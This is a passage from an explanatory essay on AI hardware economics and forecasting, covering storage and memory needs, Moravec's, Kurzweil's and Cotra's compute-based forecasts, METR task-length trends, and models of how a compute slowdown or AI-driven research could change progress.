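For the same reason, the best available performance has become more expensive even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computing, the best model still costs ten times as much to run. More efficient algorithms have therefore not reduced the demand for hardware.

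### How much storage AI needs

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large collection of training text might have 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each:

15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes (TB).

The filtered training text would fit on two of Seagate's 44 TB drives. The space it needs cost about $900 at the average disk price of 2025. A developer also keeps several copies and much more unfiltered text, but a hundred times as much storage would have cost only about $90,000.

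Other kinds of data take up more room. The figures below use round numbers to show the scale.

| Data | Assumptions | Size | 44 TB drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 2 |
| A year of chat logs | A billion users, 10,000 tokens each per week | 2,100 TB | 47 |
| Saved model states | A trillion parameters, saved every hour for 90 days | 26,000 TB | 590 |
| Video | 100 million hours at 5 megabits per second | 225,000 TB | 5,100 |

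Video is large because each second contains many images, and compression removes only part of the repetition. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, as much as about 560 million tokens of text. Companies that train models on video or generate it for users therefore need far more disk space than those that work only with text.

Logs record what users and models write. Chat alone produces little data, but AI agents can work for hours and save documents, program output and screenshots. If agents produced a thousand times as much data as the chat in the table, the logs would come to about 2 exabytes a year, or 0.13 percent of the disk capacity that manufacturers shipped in 2025.

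Developers save the state of a model during training so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Each saved state includes the model's parameters and usually two running averages for each parameter, which the training program uses to calculate how far to adjust that parameter. At four bytes for each of these three numbers, the saved state of a model with a trillion parameters takes up 12 TB. Developers delete most of these copies later. Speed is a bigger problem than space because the processors may have to wait while the program saves. A single disk that writes 0.25 GB per second would take 13 hours to store 12 TB. Saving it in a minute would take about 800 such disks working in parallel, or fewer flash drives.

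AI companies' demand for storage matters more to the storage industry, where it has contributed to the present shortage of disks and flash, than to the cost of AI. Hard disk sales for all uses totaled about $25 billion in 2025, one eighth of what buyers spent on AI chips. If disk density stopped improving, companies that work with video would pay more for storage, but the effect on training compute would be small.

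### Why fast memory runs out first

Hard disks are too slow for a processor to work from directly. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, a B300 takes 0.018 seconds per word to read the parameters from its HBM. Reading the same 140 gigabytes from one hard disk at 0.25 gigabytes per second would take more than nine minutes, about 30,000 times as long. Denser disks would hardly help. Even if reading speed rose in proportion to the number of bits along each track, doubling the density would make the disk perhaps 40 percent faster.

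The parameters must therefore stay in fast memory while the model runs, together with a record of each user's conversation. During training, the running averages must be there too. The 12 TB state of a trillion-parameter model fills about a quarter of one 44 TB disk drive, but it takes up all the HBM of 42 B300 processors. So a larger model needs more processors to hold it, even when fewer could do the arithmetic.

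Micron estimated 2025 worldwide sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at $35 billion, nearly twice the 2024 figure. That is more than the revenue from all hard disks, although disks hold vastly more data.

More memory and faster links between chips can also raise the useful output of AI hardware, even if arithmetic speed stays the same. Epoch AI calculated how much work AI agents could do on the world's chips, using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. That capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 2.6. Forecasts that count only FLOP/s can therefore underestimate progress when memory improves quickly and overestimate it when memory is short.

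## What AI forecasts assume about hardware

Forecasters have used the falling cost of computing to predict human-level AI since the 1970s. They estimate how much computing such an AI would need, then work out when that much will be affordable. Their assumptions about hardware have mostly been more accurate than those about spending and algorithms. Training compute now grows so much faster than chips improve that recent forecasts depend mainly on how long spending can keep growing, and on what happens to AI progress once that growth stops.

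### Moravec's and Kurzweil's brain estimates

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. He chose the retina because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did similar work. He estimated that it makes a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

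Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the target. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would use one to imitate a person when real people were far cheaper. He therefore asked when a $1,000 machine would be fast enough. Computing per dollar had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He estimated that if the latest pace continued, such a machine would arrive in the 2020s.

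Moravec's targets for computing speed rose over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled estimating 10¹² operations per second in 1974 and 10¹³ in the mid-1980s, when he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. He later raised the target to ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but the date stayed at about 2030 because the cost of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s.

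The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons instead. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶, is 200 times Moravec's figure. He also assumed that growth would keep speeding up. In the formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines, computing per dollar doubles about every 14 months in 2001 and every 11 months by 2023, the year he expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of a brain. (In Scientific American (2008) he said around 2020, with most of the software following by 2029.)

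Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the date by relatively few years. This is true if computing doubles every year, since a 200-fold increase then takes less than eight years. If it doubles every 2.5 years, the same increase takes about 19 years.

Moravec's hardware forecast has turned out well. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second by the end of 2025. Moravec's $1,000 from 1998 is worth roughly $2,000 now, so buyers reached his target on schedule, although they used specialised chips and he had counted the instructions of general-purpose computers. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was about 300 times too high after adjusting for inflation. If the present doubling time of 1.7 years holds, his inflation-adjusted $1,000 will buy the forecast 2 × 10¹⁶ operations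 per second around 2037.

Moravec was wrong about spending. AI companies did not wait for $1,000 machines, because they can copy a model as often as they like once they have trained it. He had described this advantage himself but left it out of his forecast.

### Cotra's 2020 report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, not just to run one. Her report, known as Bio Anchors, combined several estimates from biology, ranging from the computing a human brain does to all the computing animal brains did during evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined range covered more than 20 orders of magnitude.

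To get a date, Cotra forecast the price of computing, how much companies would spend on a training run, and algorithmic progress. Combining the three gives "effective compute". She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years. Her median date was about 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra was close on both hardware prices and spending. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which was slightly pessimistic for AI chips as a whole and about right for arithmetic in an unchanged number format. Her main error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

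Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, a 68 percent gain in efficiency each year. She lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. But even the original rate would have been far too low. Astral Codex Ten explains that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old task, while many more remained at the frontier.

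A blogger called Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. This was a fair objection to a forecast of 2050, because computing becomes 4,096 times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years for 30 years. The objection matters much less for a forecast of 2030, because computing would be only 16 times cheaper by then at the same rate.

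Cotra assumed that hardware would improve at a steady rate. In 2023, Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* instead made progress in hardware and algorithms depend on research effort, to which AI can contribute. This change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The same model gives about 2030 when measured growth rates replace the original guesses.

### How growth rates move the forecast year

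Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI needs a training run of 10³⁰ operations. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, so training compute has to grow 2,000-fold, or about 11 doublings. The time this takes is

years = log₂(2,000) / (1/T + s),

where T is the doubling time of price-performance in years and s is the number of times spending doubles each year. Algorithmic progress adds to the denominator in the same way.

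| Assumption | T = 1.5 years | T = 2.5 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spending | 2041 | 2052 | 11 years |
| Spending doubles every year | 2032 | 2033 | 1.3 years |
| Spending doubles every year until 2030, then stays constant | 2034 | 2040 | 6 years |
| Constant spending, algorithms improve threefold a year | 2030 | 2031 | 0.7 years |

The doubling time of hardware has little effect on a forecast while spending grows or algorithms improve much faster than hardware, but it matters again as soon as that faster growth stops. The same is true of errors in the estimate of how much computing the AI needs. If it needs ten times as much as estimated, the forecast date moves back by 5 to 8 years with constant spending, but by only 2 to 2.4 years if spending doubles annually.

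The last row assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate even if companies never buy more computing. Current forecasters disagree mainly about whether algorithms can do that.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

Many recent forecasts extend a trend in what AI can do, so they do not need an estimate of the brain's computing power. The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An AI agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, according to METR's fitted curve.

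In METR's first series, from 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models went from tasks of about an hour in March 2025 to tasks of as much as 27 hours in November 2026, measured on a newer and harder set of tasks.

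| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 1.5 times |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5 times |
| Length of task completed half the time | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The numbers in the first two rows can be divided by one another because training compute is, by definition, money spent multiplied by operations per dollar. No definition links the number of operations to the length of a task. That link depends on algorithms, training data and how much computing the model uses while it works, and it can change from year to year. So although task length doubles 5.7 times for each doubling of chip performance per dollar, this ratio doesn't show that better chips cause 5.7 doublings or supply 1/5.7 of the progress.

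Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index on which the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on that scale has no doubling time.

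The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how METR estimates human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the completion times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January version and estimated the times for the rest.

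Long horizons also may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found.

Even people close to the measurements find them hard to predict. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. A model reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though the tasks had changed in the meantime.

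### If spending can no longer outrun hardware

Better chips supply only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, so the growth must slow sharply when companies can't keep raising their spending. There is a strong case that AI progress will slow too, because researchers need computing both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a model. Task length depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. The growth rate of A is proportional to

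E^λ / A^β,

where E is the computing used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. For this rate to stay constant, A must grow at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, it follows that

growth in task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in computing,

where γ is the percentage gain in task length from 1 percent more training compute, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth in computing therefore halves the growth in task length.

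Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. They apply the model to OpenAI's spending plans as reported in 2025, in which computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would then reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implied. Reaching 80 percent reliability on these tasks would be delayed by seven years. The most distant goals are delayed the most because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

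To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with training compute along nearly the same straight line in both families, but flattened slightly at the top. Allowing for this flattening increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The evidence is thin because it covers only two families, and the task lengths for most of these models were inferred from scores on other tests.

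The larger difficulty is that task length has recently doubled almost twice as fast as the model predicts, without a comparable jump in the growth of computing. If computing grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the model predicts that task length will double about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, probably explain much of the difference. On Epoch AI's index, they have improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. If reasoning was a one-time gain, progress will slow towards the pace the model predicts.

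A slowdown in computing growth would matter even at the new pace. If growth in computing fell from fourfold a year to the 49 percent a year that better chips provide, and growth in task length fell in proportion, task length would double about once a year instead of every 3.6 months. It would then take almost three years, instead of nine or ten months, to grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours.

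This view would gain support if growth in training compute slowed and growth in task length, measured on the same set of tasks, slowed within a year or so afterward. Data-centre construction should show some signs of a compute slowdown in advance. Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites take about two years to build, so companies are already deciding how much computing they will have in late 2028.

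### Whether AI research can replace extra computing

Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption the possibility that AI systems doing the research could grow quickly in number and skill even when computing power does not grow. Better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, who would find better algorithms. Forecasters call this loop a software-only singularity if it keeps accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power.

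An extended version of their model shows what that would take. It replaces E with a mix of computing and research labour, with labour given a weight α of about 0.67. Suppose computing stays fixed and AI labour grows as A^k. Progress then speeds up only if

k × α × λ/β > 1,

which, with the estimates above, means that k must exceed 1.57. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which gives a k of only 1. To pass the threshold, each doubling would have to about triple the useful labour, so the AI researchers would have to become more skilled as well as more numerous.

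METR estimated that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of about two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that moderately better models have greatly increased research labour. He also argues that a twofold speed-up from labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments prevents any such gain.

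Davidson still considers an accelerating loop far from inevitable. Computing power could become the bottleneck later, and some algorithms may be useful or discoverable only at larger training scales. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

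AI may also be weakest at the parts of research that matter most here. Epoch AI found that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. An automated laboratory would have to choose well what to study, and those choices are harder to check than code.

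The best evidence for this view would be a company whose computing power stayed flat for a year while its models improved as fast as before, including on tasks that need judgement. A speed-up that appears only where computing power is also growing fast cannot show that the view is right, because the added computing power might explain it.

### AI in chip design and manufacture

The idea that computers speed up their own improvement is older than modern AI. Moravec noted that engineers automated more design steps in the 1980s, while the time to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months. Kurzweil based his forecast on the same feedback. In his model, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing in use. These two assumptions alone produce exponential growth,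 and rising spending on computers increases the growth rate.

But the growth rate fell after 2005, even though the world was using far more computing, because research productivity was falling. This view is right only if AI helps chip engineers much more than earlier design software did.

AI might speed up hardware progress by taking over work that engineers previously did, though the gains so far have been small. Google researchers reported in 2021 that a neural network could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months, and Google used the method for its own AI chips. Other researchers disputed how far it beat existing software. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future chip. AlphaEvolve also sped up a program used to train Google's models, which cut training time by 1 percent.

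AI can help fastest with improvements that don't require new factories. Better software can be running on existing chips within days, and existing factories can make better-designed chips. These improvements can be large, as Nvidia's gains since 2016 show, but many can be made only once.

Manufacturing takes much longer. A new TSMC node takes five to seven years, and a factory takes two to three years to build. AI can shorten the simulation and analysis, but engineers still have to process test wafers, install machines and find out why chips fail. If AI reduced the time between nodes by a quarter, transistor density would double about every 8.5 years instead of the 11.4 years that TSMC's plans imply. That would help the chip industry considerably but add little to AI progress before the mid-2030s.

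The first sign that AI is speeding up hardware should therefore be a jump in useful work per watt between two chips that are made on the same node and use the same number format. Faster progress in manufacturing would show up later, as shorter gaps between nodes or as density gains well above A14's 20 percent in the nodes that follow it after 2030.
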